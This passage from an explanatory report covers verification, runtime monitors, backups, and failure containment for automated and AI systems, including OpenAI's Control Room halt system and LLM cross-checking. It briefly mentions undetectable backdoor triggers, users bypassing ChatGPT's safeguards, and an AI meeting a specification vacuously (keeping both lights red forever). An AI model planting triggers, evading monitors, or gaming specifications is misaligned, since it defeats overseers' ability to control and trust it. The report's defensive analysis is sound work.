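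The verifiers themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network that only narrowly satisfies a property may behave differently on a real machine. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check.

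Much less has been proved about large language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the main verification methods still work only on small networks, and that most defences, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantee. It predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies some facts about GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, but only about its early layers and for very small changes to their input. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims instead to prove a limit on how often a model produces unsafe output.

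Large language models are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because nobody has a formula that defines harmful text. UNIDIR's statement is out of date for precisely defined properties of many networks, but it still fairly describes the behaviour of a large language model as a whole.

### When AI systems write the proofs

By late 2026, AI systems could write long machine-checked proofs and software that searches for proofs. Developers built one such tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came second in the competition, settling 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

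Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so if a small, reliable checker accepts a proof, the AI system that wrote it need not be trustworthy. Historically, the effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, but Ammann expects AI to change that. Reducing this effort would also help with software that changes often, because a proof about one version does not automatically carry over to the next.

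Checking a proof does not show whether the property it proves is the right one. An AI system asked for a traffic controller that provably never shows two green lights at once could supply one that keeps both lights red forever. Ammann writes that as proof search expands, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to examine these most carefully.

Fonseca and colleagues wrote a program that tests a specification by disabling parts of working code and checking whether verification then fails. If verification still succeeds, the specification probably leaves something out. The same test would work on specifications written by AI. *VerusEval* (2026) sets out to judge such specifications by more than whether a verifier accepts them.

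### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from software to the effects of AI on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. It would require three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
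- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee could be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a limit on the probability that it will.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue mainly that tests cannot justify enough confidence in an AI system's safety. OpenAI had people evaluate ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to detect from outside. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but after engineers developed a better theory, the failure rate fell to less than 0.4 per cent a decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, though a bridge's surroundings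 are far simpler than those a general-purpose AI system would face.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. To prove that a system will never harm a person, its developers would need formal definitions of harm and causation, which Dalrymple and colleagues concede are not easy to produce. The proposal also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is close to the complete foresight that Leveson thought engineers lacked. Farrell and colleagues, writing about autonomous systems in general, say that modelling an unpredictable physical environment is one of the main challenges for verification.

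Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer. A world model does not have to predict exactly what will happen. It can err on the side of caution by allowing for more outcomes than are possible. Developers could also use several models and specifications at once to reflect their uncertainty. This helps with known uncertainties, but less with an effect that none of the models includes. As with reliability estimates, even a small doubt about whether the models are adequate can matter more than the limit the proof gives.

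The best-known attempt to put the idea into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple set up at ARIA, a British government research agency. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers", but has become less ambitious in this respect. By May 2026, Ammann, who had taken over as director, considered timely international agreement on this less likely.

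The programme had also cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the work, because general models were improving faster than expected. It moved the money into verification tools and focused first on cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple proposed starting with a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

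It is much easier to prove things about a firewall than about an AI system operating in the world, because a firewall's specification defines which messages may pass, not what counts as harm. For machines with learned controllers, Ammann suggests adding a monitor and a backup controller and certifying the combined system. Engineers may then be able to prove that the simpler monitor and backup keep the machine within safe limits, without proving much about the learned controller.

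## Monitors and backups during operation

A monitor and a backup controller can keep a machine safe even if nobody can predict everything its main controller will do. The monitor only has to detect when the machine is close to a state in which the backup could no longer keep it safe. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s.

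Sha explains the principle with a sorting task in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot verify a faster one. They let the fast program rearrange a list, but not add, delete or change any item. A simple check then shows whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final list is therefore correct whatever faults the fast program has.

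A monitor often cannot check whether a steering command is the right one, though it can easily check whether a list is in order. Sha therefore proposes that the monitor accept any command that leaves the machine in a state the backup can still handle, and reject the rest.

### The Simplex design

A Simplex system has four elements:

- An advanced controller runs the machine most of the time. It may be a neural network, and the safety argument does not depend on it.
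- A simple controller, which engineers have verified, can keep the machine safe from a known range of states, called recoverable states.
- A monitor checks the machine's state and the advanced controller's next command.
- A switching rule gives control to the simple controller before the machine can leave the recoverable states.

Harm can become unavoidable before it happens. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which no brakes could stop in time. The rule for switching to the backup must therefore account for speed as well as distance.

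Suppose a car is heading for a stationary obstacle, and the simple controller can only brake, which reduces the car's speed by 5 metres per second every second. At *v* metres per second, the car needs *v*²/10 metres to stop, so at 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres. But half a second passes between the monitor's measurement and the brakes taking hold. Because the engineers don't trust the advanced controller, they must assume that it accelerates as hard as the car can during this half-second, at 3 metres per second every second.

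| Speed at measurement | Distance covered in the half-second | Braking distance afterwards | Switch when the obstacle is this close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 5.4 m | 13.2 m | 18.6 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 10.4 m | 46.2 m | 56.6 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 15.4 m | 99.2 m | 114.6 m |

If a car travelling at 20 metres per second held its speed during the delay, a rule that switched at 50 metres would be enough to avoid the obstacle. If the car accelerated instead, it would hit the obstacle at about 8 metres per second.

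The safety argument proceeds step by step from a recoverable starting state. At each measurement, either the next command keeps the car in a recoverable state, or the simple controller takes over and stops it. So the car never reaches the obstacle, whatever the advanced controller does. Developers can retrain or replace the advanced controller without repeating this argument, which is a great advantage for learned components. Zheng and colleagues propose a Simplex layer for vehicles that use large AI models, with switching thresholds based partly on test results. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

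The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement, according to Sha. Its normal flight controller is complex and was introduced with the aircraft. The secondary controller uses rules that were developed for the Boeing 747 and had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

### What the backup needs

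The switching distance in the braking example depends on the figures assumed for the road and the car. If rain halves the braking force, the car needs 102.8 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If the monitor still switches at 56.6 metres, the car could hit the obstacle at about 15 metres per second. Engineers could set the monitor to use the wet-road distance at all times, but on a dry road the backup would then take control more than 46 metres too early, and might brake for obstacles that the advanced controller was about to steer around.

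In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this waste by calculating recoverable states in advance for many conditions. During operation, the monitor uses the ones that fit the current conditions and can choose among several backup controllers. They tested the method in simulation and on a real wheeled robot. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults and when a learned controller was driving. The monitor's calculations took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

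The backup also needs a safe state to put the system in. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that ground vehicles can stop, aeroplanes can circle and spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. But stopping is not always safe. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, stopped Waymo cars blocked streets. A monitor that checked only for collisions would have classed a stationary car as safe even if it was blocking an ambulance.

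Designers must also decide when to return control to the advanced controller. If control returns as soon as the machine is barely safe, the two controllers may alternate many times a second. Some systems therefore keep the backup in control until the machine meets a stricter condition.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if the monitor and the backup both run in every control cycle, so an operating-system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. Sha's group planned to put the backup on a separate chip, where a fault in the operating system could not affect it.

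Verifying the backup in advance can be difficult too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup's plans during operation instead. The system uses a plan only if it passes the check, and otherwise uses an earlier plan that passed. In a case study, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions this way, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. However, the check has to finish in time, and its reliability depends on the model it uses to predict the aircraft's movements.

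### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter jets is designed on the assumption that the controller, in this case the pilot, may fail. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force, describes how the system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is close and the pilot does not respond to a warning, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity, then returns control to the pilot.

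In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" three times. Auto GCAS, which needed no information about why the pilot had stopped flying, took over at about the time of the third call, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

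In development tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the 3/*n* rule, its failure rate in such conditions is at most about one in 560. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, it has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force had expected it to save ten lives over the F-16 fleet's remaining service life.

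The count of saves is good evidence that the system works, but it leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. What counts as a save is also partly a matter of judgement. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing*, the Air Force credits the system with saving three F-22s, while Lockheed Martin regards only one as definite.

The system's first requirement is to do no harm, for example by never manoeuvring beyond the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. The second is not to interfere with normal flying, which for a fighter includes flying low and in close formation. Preventing collisions comes third. The system therefore acts very late. *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (The Aviationist, 2022) reports that it was originally planned to step in about 1.5 seconds before the point of no return.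 Pilots can also override it, and would probably do so often if it kept interrupting them.

Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain map, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. A position error could make it act too late, or act when there is no danger. The Accident Investigation Board (2021) that examined a fatal F-16 crash in December 2020 found that the pilot had become disoriented at night, and listed degraded GPS tracking as a contributing factor. A GPS problem could in principle distract a pilot and weaken Auto GCAS at the same time, though the board's finding does not show that Auto GCAS was at fault in this crash.

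The US Navy is also about to install Auto GCAS on two of its jet types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. In civil aviation, Garmin's Autoland can land an aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. More than 2,500 aircraft have it, but Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded use in a real emergency, which succeeded. For now, confidence in Autoland has to come almost entirely from its tests, because a system that failed half the time would still have a 50% chance of succeeding in a single emergency.

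### Monitors for driving

Auto GCAS protects against one well-defined hazard, but a self-driving vehicle can also fail without colliding with anything. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a vehicle that had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and finish within a fuel budget. They introduced faults into the planner's commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, and compared six configurations in 108 runs each.

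| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Average interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Mission rules, checked only for the present moment | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety, looking ahead | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Collision avoidance (ORCA, an existing method) | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Simplex for driving safety | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Driving safety and mission rules, looking ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

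Three of the monitors checked only driving safety and detected no mission faults. This is unsurprising, because the researchers chose faults those monitors had no rules for. It still shows how narrow a monitor's protection can be, since it covers only the conditions someone has written down.

The monitor that checked mission rules only for the present moment detected faults but did not increase the number of successful missions. By the time the vehicle had broken a rule, it was often too late to recover. When Tsai and Hariri let the best monitor look only one step ahead, the vehicle completed 52 per cent of its missions, compared with 72 per cent for four steps. Looking more than four steps ahead hardly helped.

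The benefit did not depend on the kind of controller. In a smaller trial of 36 runs per method, a neural network gave the commands. It completed 28 per cent of missions by itself, 25 per cent with a driving-safety monitor and 75 per cent with the full monitor. But in runs without faults, the full monitor wrongly rejected 8 per cent of feasible commands when it looked four steps ahead.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 runs that failed despite the full monitor. In all of them the backup took over but could not save the mission. They mainly blame the backup's limited abilities, since it mostly kept to its lane and slowed down, which was often not enough in dense traffic. However, in nine of the 30 runs the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all, and in 24 the vehicle also failed on driving safety. In the Simplex design, engineers are supposed to know which states the backup can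 recover from before they choose the switching rule, and a backup that only usually works cannot guarantee recovery from those states.

### When a safety device adds danger

A monitor is also another part that can interact with the others, which was Perrow's objection to backups. The zirconium that blocked the coolant at the Fermi reactor in 1966 had been added as a safety measure. Perrow also argued that safety devices may encourage people to take more risks, and UNIDIR adds that backups make a system harder for operators to understand.

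Suppose a machine would crash once in a million hours without a monitor. The monitor prevents 99 per cent of these crashes, but causes a crash of its own once in 10 million hours by taking over when it should not. In 100 million hours, the machine would crash 11 times instead of 100, and the monitor would cause ten of the 11 crashes. If the monitor caused a crash once in every million hours, the machine would be slightly safer without it. Perrow's argument is therefore a reason to count the accidents a safety device causes as well as those it prevents, but not to reject every device. The Air Force's decision to put "do no harm" first suggests that its engineers took this danger seriously.

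Dulac and colleagues find Perrow's argument about redundancy (duplicate parts or procedures) compelling, but think he was wrong to treat redundancy as the only way to make a system safer. They rank redundancy and protective systems among the least effective and most expensive methods, and would rather remove the hazard. That is good advice where it is possible, but some hazards can't be removed, such as the ground beneath a fighter jet.

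### What shared causes do to the numbers

Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous case in 100. If engineers add an equally good monitor that fails independently, both will miss the same case only once in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses have a shared cause, such as fog. Out of 10,000 dangerous cases, each monitor misses 100, and both miss the same ten because of the shared cause. Each monitor's other 90 misses are independent, so they coincide in 10,000 × 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.81 cases on average. Both monitors therefore miss the same case 10.81 times in 10,000, or about once in 925.

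| Number of monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

In the last column, the third monitor barely lowers the rate, and adding more monitors could not bring it below one in 1,000. At that point, engineers gain more by removing the shared cause.

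A shared cause of failure can come from outside the machine. Dulac and colleagues describe an L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the oil plugs on each one. Having three engines protects against a random fault in one, but not against the same maintenance mistake on all three. Each joint in the space shuttle Challenger's boosters had a second sealing ring behind the first, which was part of why managers felt able to launch in cold weather. The failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second.

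In a Simplex system, the backup is different from the advanced controller, so the two are less likely to share a design fault. They may still share sensors, brakes and a power supply. The braking rule above needs the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from the same neural network that guides the advanced controller, and the network does not detect the obstacle, neither controller will brake. A proof that the switching rule is correct does not rule out this failure, because the proof holds only if the monitor has accurate data on the car's position and surroundings. A separate sensor can reduce this problem, but fog can affect both cameras and laser scanners.

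### Programs and models that make the same mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) shows how large the effect of shared mistakes can be. Students at two American universities worked independently from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

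On a million test inputs, 23 of the 27 versions gave the right answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed at once. The exact ratio applies only to this program and these students.

Language models now raise the same problem, because developers often use one model to check another's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar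 errors. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their makers and designs differed.

Correlated errors can greatly weaken a check. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of questions, and a system accepts an answer when both give it. If their errors were independent and they had three wrong answers to choose from, they would agree on a wrong answer in about 0.33 per cent of cases. But if the second model is wrong half the time when the first one is, and they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases, the figure is 3 per cent, nine times as high. Comparing the two answers still catches most errors, but an engineer who assumes independence will expect it to catch far more than it does.

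Checking a model's output with a different kind of program may be better than checking it with a different model. A program that tests whether a robot's route crosses a wall has its own faults, but it probably won't make the same mistakes as a language model that planned the route. Likewise, the check in Sha's sorting example is so strong because it does not sort anything itself.

### People as backups

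Many systems rely on a person to step in if the automation fails, but this backup can fail for the same reason as the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Experts quoted by UNIDIR say people do this more when they have little time. A supervisor who sees only the computer's conclusion, as some Patriot crews did, is not an independent check.

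People also lose attention and skill when they have little to do. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports an American aviation safety committee's warning that over-reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain. Improving the automation can make this worse. If a machine needs help once in 10,000 hours, a supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year will wait an average of five years for the first real emergency.

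False alarms make it even harder to respond. Suppose a real emergency occurs in one hour out of 10,000 and always triggers an alarm, but a false alarm occurs in one hour out of 100. About 99 per cent of alarms will then be false, and the supervisor will learn to ignore alarms.

UNIDIR also warns that automation usually changes human work rather than simply replacing it, and may make it more demanding. Surprises are most likely when the machine acts without immediate instructions, its users do not fully understand how it works, and it gives them little information about what it is doing or will do next.

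Even an attentive person may have too little time. A driver who has looked away from the road might need five seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. At 20 metres per second, the car would travel 100 metres in that time and another 40 while braking, for a total of 140 metres, compared with 56.6 metres for the automatic backup. The instructor over Arizona was watching closely and noticed the danger thousands of feet before Auto GCAS acted, but could only shout over the radio.

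People are more useful as backups when a problem develops slowly and they have their own source of information. For example, a supervisor with a separate map could notice that a delivery vehicle had missed a stop and would have several minutes to send it back.

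## Designing for less coupling and smaller damage

A supervisor has several minutes to redirect a lost delivery vehicle because the vehicle is slow and its mistake affects little else. Designers can build in this kind of slack by accepting that some failures will surprise them, and limiting how far each one can spread and how much harm it can do before someone corrects it. To do this, they need to know how the parts are connected, even if they can't predict the failure.

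### Damage potential

Scharre defines damage potential as the damage a failing autonomous system could do before a person could correct it. A weapon's damage potential depends on its inherent hazard (a 2,000-pound bomb is more dangerous than a taser), how soon someone can intervene, how fast it can attack, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Identical weapons are likely to share software flaws, so armed forces also have to add up the damage potential of every unit in use at the same time.

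Scharre gives no formula, but a simple one shows how some of these factors combine:

wrong strikes = number of units × the smaller of (ammunition) and (firing rate × time to correction)

Suppose a drone carries four missiles and can fire one every ten minutes. If nobody can contact it during an eight-hour flight, a fault could make it fire all four at the wrong targets, and 50 such drones could make 200 wrong strikes. If controllers could stop each drone within 20 minutes of its first mistake, each could make at most two wrong strikes, or 100 in all. Giving each drone only one missile would lower the total to at most 50, even if nobody could contact them.

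Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars, two of them existing munitions and two hypothetical drones. All four could use the same sensor and targeting program, which in this example mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | What a person decides | Time to search for targets | Wrong targets it could hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile (HARM) | To fire at a particular known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One |
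| Loitering munition (Harpy) | To attack radars somewhere in a wide area | More than 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone that needs approval | Whether to attack each target it finds | Hours, but each missile has only minutes | One per approval |
| Fully autonomous drone | To send it to a wide area | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as its missiles allow |

The Harpy is more dangerous than the HARM, even if their warheads are the same size, because it has more time and space to find a wrong target. Operators can stop launching Harpies but may be unable to recall those already in the air. A fully autonomous drone can return to base, so it could also patrol during a crisis, when an attack its commanders did not intend could start a war.

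These differences matter even if autonomous weapons make fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a one in 1,000 chance of a wrong strike on any day. Together they will average about one wrong strike a day and almost never make ten. Suppose instead that 1,000 identical weapons share a fault that appears on one day in 10,000 and makes each of them strike wrongly once. The weapons average a tenth as many wrong strikes as the soldiers, but all 1,000 happen on the same day. Scharre argues that differences between people protect them from mass failures like this. That protection is weaker if people all rely on the same computer's labels, as the Patriot crews did.

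### Separation in air traffic

Air traffic control limits how much one aircraft's mistake affects the others. Controllers divide the sky into sectors, each managed by one person or a small team. American controllers using radar on long-distance routes normally keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

If two airliners fly the same route five miles apart and the second is 60 knots faster, it needs five minutes to catch up, which is plenty of time for a controller to notice. If they fly towards each other at 480 knots each, they cover the five miles in about 19 seconds. The same distance provides much less slack in the second case, so controllers have to separate aircraft on crossing or opposite routes much earlier.

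Sectors also keep problems local. If one becomes too busy, controllers can hold or slow flights about to enter it. But whenever a flight crosses into another sector, one team must give the next the right information about it. Adding sectors reduces each team's work but creates more of these handovers, and each one can go wrong.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

Separate sectors can still fail together if they share a communications network. On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, halted departures nationwide from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. According to the agency's first account, in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had flooded the network and disrupted radar feeds and radio communications at 17 of the 22 centres that control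 long-distance flights. Operators cancelled 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the ground stop.

The FAA traced the flood to a radar station in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas. The contractor L3Harris, which owns and operates the network, had been installing a new router at El Dorado. The network stabilized when L3Harris blocked both sites.

FAA administrator Bryan Bedford described the sequence to Congress on 1 December, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). A technician had tried to install the router on 21 October and failed. On the second attempt, the router could not configure itself properly because of a fault in the main fibre-optic line that the technician did not know about. The technician forced the change through, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line.

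Others involved have given different explanations:

| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Bedford | A faulty fibre line, followed by a forced installation |
| Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy | L3Harris misconfigured the router, creating a "loop of data", and monitored the network inadequately |
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent change from copper to fibre made the problem worse |
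| The router's maker | The router worked as the installer had configured it |

Duffy gave his explanation to a Senate panel on 2 December, the day after Bedford testified, according to ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026). Most of these accounts can be true together, since a faulty line could have led to a bad configuration that two incompatible routers then made worse. They differ mainly on who was responsible, and each comes from someone with an interest in the answer. Bedford called the "bad installation" only the preliminary root cause, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). After Duffy testified, the Department of Transportation asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, as ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground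 stop to Senators* (2026) reports.

Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, notes that L3Harris has not explained why the flood spread to centres across the country. Why it spread matters more to designers of such networks than the fault at El Dorado, because there will always be another faulty line or hurried technician. Network engineers have long known that looping messages can cause a flood. Hanson also mentions a 2009 FAA outage that delayed 820 flights, which the department's inspector general traced to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, now part of L3Harris.

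A rate limit, which caps how many messages one part of a system can send to the others, might have contained the flood. If each of the two sites had been limited to five connection attempts a second, they would have sent ten in total instead of 200 to 250. The FAA has not said how many its old equipment could handle, so ten might still have been too many. The agency has instead turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the trouble began and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar ones.

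About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, but all of them landed safely. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, and the ground stop kept more flights from adding to the controllers' work. The fault spread widely through the network, but separation and the ground stop limited its effects to delays and cancellations.

### Pauses in markets and AI research

The recovery from the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 suggests that even a five-second pause in trading can help, although the E-mini halt may not have been the only cause of the recovery. During a pause, automatic programs cannot react to each other's trades, and new buyers have time to notice that prices are low. The E-mini halt did not cover individual shares, some of which kept falling.

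American rules now pause trading in a single share if its price moves too far too fast. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all share trading normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent the market closes for the day.

These pauses, called circuit breakers, can also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before trading stops. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that closed trading for the day after a fall of 7 per cent. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the rush to sell may explain why they fell so fast. Traders have more reason to hurry if a breaker has low thresholds or a small gap between its first pause and its final closure.

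OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system the company has built to halt the AI models it runs in its research. The system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including the training and evaluation of agents, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room itself goes down, model output stops too, so a fault in the system will interrupt research rather than leave the models running without it.

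The 35 seconds begin when someone or something decides to intervene. If a monitor takes ten minutes to detect a problem, a faster halt would hardly help. If 1,000 agents each take one action a second, they could take 35,000 more actions after the decision. Stopping a model's output also doesn't recall a message it has already sent. OpenAI therefore also needs to limit what fast-moving agents can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes such limits, including sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) that contain models during research.

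### Releasing changes in stages

OpenAI applies different safeguards as a model moves from research to use by its own staff and then to outside customers. At each stage, the company can find problems before more people depend on the model. Staged release also protects against common-mode failures, because a faulty update can affect only the machines that have received it.

Suppose a company with 3,000 robotaxis sends new software to 30 of them first. If the software strands one car in ten each day, it will strand three on the first day instead of 300. But if it strands a given car only once in 10,000 days, a week's trial with 30 cars has about a 2 per cent chance of revealing the fault. After full release, the fault would strand a car about every three days.

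Small trials also miss problems that appear only when many systems are running. If only thirty Waymo cars had asked for help during the San Francisco power cut, they would not have overwhelmed the remote assistants. Companies can partly correct for this by reducing shared resources in proportion to the size of the trial. A trial with 1 per cent of the cars would use 1 per cent of the assistants, although small groups have more random variation than large ones.

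L3Harris had already moved thousands of sites on the FAA's network from copper to fibre, largely without interrupting service. This was good evidence that a normal installation would work, but little evidence about an installation on a faulty line. The failed attempt at El Dorado in October was a more specific warning. Requiring engineers to find out why an installation failed before trying again might have prevented the ground stop. The FAA stopped installing routers of that make after the ground stop.

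Replacing a network's equipment in stages means old and new parts have to work together for a time, which creates interactions that neither an all-old nor an all-new network would have. Replacing everything at once would avoid these interactions, but a single mistake could then disable the whole network.

### Did AI contribute to the November outages?

The ground stop was one of several American outages within a few days. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, reports the companies' explanations for the others. JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug for delayed transactions with other banks. United Airlines delayed departures because of an unspecified technology problem. Microsoft users lost access to email after a months-old bug coincided with more traffic and less server capacity, and the servers became overloaded during recovery. AWS's recovery had stalled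 in a similar way in October 2025.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI tools that write and alter software might be partly responsible. Walker describes two indirect ways this might happen. AI models can find security flaws quickly, so organisations are hurrying to update old software, and hurried changes cause faults. Engineers also write code faster with AI, which may leave reviewers with more than they can check. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Walker that companies were cutting out cross-checks, tests and safeguards to work faster and save money.

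Others doubt that AI is to blame. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, said the outages had very little in common and were cascading failures of a kind that has existed for decades. The tracking site Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports that week, the most in a year, but the 30-day period had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. The cluster in one week may therefore be a coincidence.

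The best direct evidence on code quality comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026), a study of one company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of code changes per developer had grown 1.8-fold, while the number of changes that developers later reversed had grown 1.4-fold, so the share reversed fell by about a fifth. Over the same period, the share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, as AI reviewers took over some of the work.

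This is reassuring about the average change, but less so about outages. The total number of faults matters to users, and by this measure each developer was producing 40 per cent more. Developers reverse a change only if they notice a problem and trace it to that change. They could miss a fault that causes trouble months later in combination with heavy traffic, as Microsoft's did.

Wider evidence also suggests that human review has become less thorough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the growing volume of changes has outpaced human reviewers at many organisations, which can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that by June 2026, the number of reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level for changes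 made with AI, and to 46 per cent for other changes. But fewer comments could also mean that the code was better, and the share of non-AI changes that received a review had stayed at about 80 per cent.

None of these studies examined the November outages. The official explanations for the ground stop all involve a router and its installation, and none mentions AI-written code. Chase and United have given too little detail to judge. AI-assisted coding may well be making outages more common, but nobody has shown that it caused any of these.

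### What slack costs

Slack usually makes a system slower or more expensive. Suppose requests arrive at random at a single server and take a minute each on average, with random variation. If the server is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) minutes.

| How busy the server normally is | Average wait | Average wait if demand rises by 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute | 1.2 minutes |
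| 80% | 4 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 99 minutes |
| 95% | 19 minutes | Grows without limit |

A company that runs its server at 95 per cent of capacity instead of 80 serves 19 per cent more requests with the same equipment. On an ordinary day, customers notice only a longer wait. But if demand rises by 10 per cent, requests arrive faster than the server can handle them and the queue keeps growing, whereas a server running at 80 per cent could still cope.

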